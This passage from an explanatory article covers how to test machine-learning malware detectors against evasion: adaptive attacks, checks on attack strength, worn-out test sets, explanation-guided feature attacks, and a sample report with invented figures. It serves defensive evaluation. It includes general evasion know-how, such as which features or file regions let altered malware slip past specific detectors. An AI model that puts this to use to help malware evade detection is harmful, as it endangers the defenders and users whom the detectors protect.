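If four of five files first evade detection at 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 KB, and the fifth never does, recall at 50 KB is three out of five. The same paper also recommends plotting recall against attack strength, such as the number of attempts. Two detectors may both end at zero recall, but one that gets there after 100 steps resisted the attack longer than one that gets there after ten.

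The Android figures come from a feature-space attack, so some of the altered apps might not work. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also split apps from 2011 to 2018 at random, so the training set can include apps newer than those in the test set. They report attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, although a 20% test split of their collection would contain only about 2,300.

### Attacks that account for the defence

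A test can overstate a defence's robustness if it doesn't use an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. When σ-binary targeted only PAD-SMA's main network, the second network flagged nearly all the altered apps, and 3.32% evaded detection. When the attack also had to get past the second network, 94.56% evaded detection.

Before testing, evaluators should set a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities and determines which of these results counts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random number for each scan, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Signatures stored on a customer's machine are a poor secret by this standard. A stated threat model also makes a claim of robustness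 testable. If a vendor claims robustness only to added content, an attack that rewrites code doesn't refute the claim, although it shows how little the claim covers.

A test that includes an adaptive attack can still be misleading. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the original evaluations had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they conclude that such attacks cannot be automated. A benchmark that runs the same attacks on every detector can compare them fairly, but it is likely to overstate the robustness of an unusual one.

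Testers can check the attack itself, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests several ways:

- Raise the budget until recall falls to about zero. If recall stays high with no limit, the attack is probably faulty.
- Double the number of attempts. If recall falls noticeably, the original number was too low.
- Run the attack on a similar detector without the defence, where it should succeed easily.
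- Try random changes. If they evade on files where the optimised attack failed, the optimised attack needs work.
- Compare white-box and query attacks. If the query attack does better, the defence may be hiding the gradient without removing the weakness.

With no limit on changes, a good attack should succeed almost every time, so σ-binary's 94.56% success rate against PAD-SMA mostly confirms that the attack works. Its 36.34% success rate with at most ten changed features is a better measure of the defence's strength.

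For malware, the check needs an exception, because the test limits the kinds of change as well as their size. A flat curve is believable when the detector's design explains it. For example, BBDnn ignores everything after the first 100 KB of a file, so content added beyond that point has no effect. A tester can confirm the explanation by allowing another kind of change, such as edits near the start of the file.

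### Why a fixed set of altered files wears out

Published collections of altered malware, like Košťál and Jureček's, save testers a lot of work. But once developers train a detector on such a collection, or on other output from the same generators, high recall on it is little evidence that the detector will catch malware altered by other attacks. The same applies to the hardened detectors described earlier.

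The set also loses value when developers keep using it to choose between models, even if nobody trains on it. Arp and colleagues note that methods developed on a well-known dataset are shaped by knowledge of its test data, and they recommend adding more recent data. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector on 700 altered files, and each version has a true recall of 50%. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the results were independent, the best of the 20 would average about 53.5%, and the developer would report an improvement that doesn't exist. Different versions of one detector usually make similar errors, so the gain from chance would be smaller.

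An old set of adversarial samples is still useful for checking that a new version has not lost an ability the previous one had. To support claims about robustness, testers need new samples, made against the version under test from malware that its developers have not used.

### Explaining why a file got through

Counting missed files doesn't tell a defender whether the detector has a lasting weakness or merely learned a quirk of its training data. Explanation methods can help by dividing a model's score for one file among its features:

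$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

$\phi_0$ is the average score over many files, and $\phi_j$ is the amount that feature $j$ adds to or subtracts from that average for this file. Comparing these amounts before and after an attack shows which features account for the drop in score.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) built an early testing framework on this idea in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, later retitled *Mate! Are You Really Aware?*. They ranked features by how strongly, and in how many files, each one moved the verdict of a tree model for Android malware. Changing the 75 highest-ranked features cut recall from 96.87% to 14.36%. With a simpler ranking, based on how often features occur in each class, recall fell only to 76.88%.

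Two of their apps show what the explanation adds. Both started with nearly the same score, 8.31 and 8.20, where any score above 0 is classified as malware. After the same 75 changes, one app's score fell to −0.92 and it evaded detection, while the other's fell only to 2.44. The feature contributions showed that the changes had much less effect on the second app, which evaded detection only after 290 changes.

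Sun and colleagues also found that samples evaded a second model more often when the two models gave weight to the same features. The exception was a random forest, where the attack could not change 26 of the 75 top features. But the models were all trained on the same files, so a weakness they shared could still be peculiar to that data.

To find out whether a weakness comes from the training data or the model, a defender can identify the features behind the missed files, retrain the detector on files from another source or period, and repeat the attack. The Google Play address would probably lose its influence once malicious and benign apps came from the same market. MalConv's weakness to added content persisted with far more training data and probably comes from its pooling step, so fixing it may require a different model. Explanation methods are only a guide to which features matter,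 because they may divide credit misleadingly among features that carry the same information.

Sun and colleagues tried to repair their detector by retraining it without the 220 highest-ranked features. Its recall on unaltered malware was 87.78%, a loss they put at 7.34%, and it caught about 78% of altered samples, compared with under 15% for the original. However, the altered samples targeted features from a different ranking, and nobody designed a new attack for the repaired model. The attacked malware may also have overlapped with the training data. Sun and colleagues altered 5,459 of the 5,560 malicious apps in their collection and used half of the collection for training. Unless they split the files differently for this experiment, the detector had already seen the original versions of about half of the altered apps.

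### A sample test report

The report below uses invented figures for an imaginary detector. It covers only the static model, not the whole product.

| What to state | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Static model, version 4.2, trained on files first seen before July 2026; signatures and dynamic analysis switched off |
| Test files | 2,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files first seen in July and August 2026; no near-copies of training files; 310 files with uncertain labels left out |
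| Threshold and FPR | Threshold set on separate files for an FPR of 0.1%; measured FPR 0.12% (120 false alarms) |
| Clean recall | 1,800 of 2,000: 90.0%, margin 1.3 points |
| Attacker's access | Knows the design and the training data; sees the score; 500 attempts per file |
| Attacks and budgets | Header changes up to 4 KB; added content up to 1 MB; samples transferred from another model, up to 1 MB |
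| Validity check | Every evading file run beside its original in a sandbox; the two must call the same system functions |
| Recall under each attack | Headers 78%, added content 56%, transfer 82%, each out of all 2,000 files |
| Worst-case recall | 1,000 of 2,000: 50.0%, margin 2.2 points; three runs gave 49% to 51% |
| Evasion rate | 800 of the 1,800 files first caught: 44.4% |
| Broken files | 90 files evaded only in versions that no longer worked, and count as caught; worst-case recall is 45.5% if they count as evasions |
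| Checks on the attack | Recall 49% with 1,000 attempts, and 3% with no limit on size |
| Expected precision | With 1,000 malicious files in a million: 43% on unaltered malware, 29% if attackers alter all of it |
| Not tested | Rewritten code, packed files |

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends publishing the code and the trained model, so that others can find mistakes. For malware this could help attackers, and Sun and colleagues withheld their generator and samples except for approved academic use. A tester who withholds such material can still publish a record for each file, listing the original's hash, its family, its scores before and after each attack, the size of the change and whether the altered version ran. Other researchers could then recalculate the rates with a different denominator, combine the attacks or compare two detectors on the same files without receiving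 any evasive malware.
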